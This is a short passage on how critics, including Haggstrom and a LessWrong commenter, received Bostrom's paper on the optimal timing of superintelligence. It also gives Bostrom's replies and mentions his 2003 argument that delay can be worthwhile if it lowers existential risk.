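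Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, criticised *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, in a discussion on LessWrong, expected people to cite the paper as general support for acceleration, even though it disclaims any policy recommendation. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thought it was worth studying as one part of a more complex moral view.

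He had also planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but left this for future work that he said might never get done. In his 2003 paper on delayed technological development, he had already shown that, if future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk.
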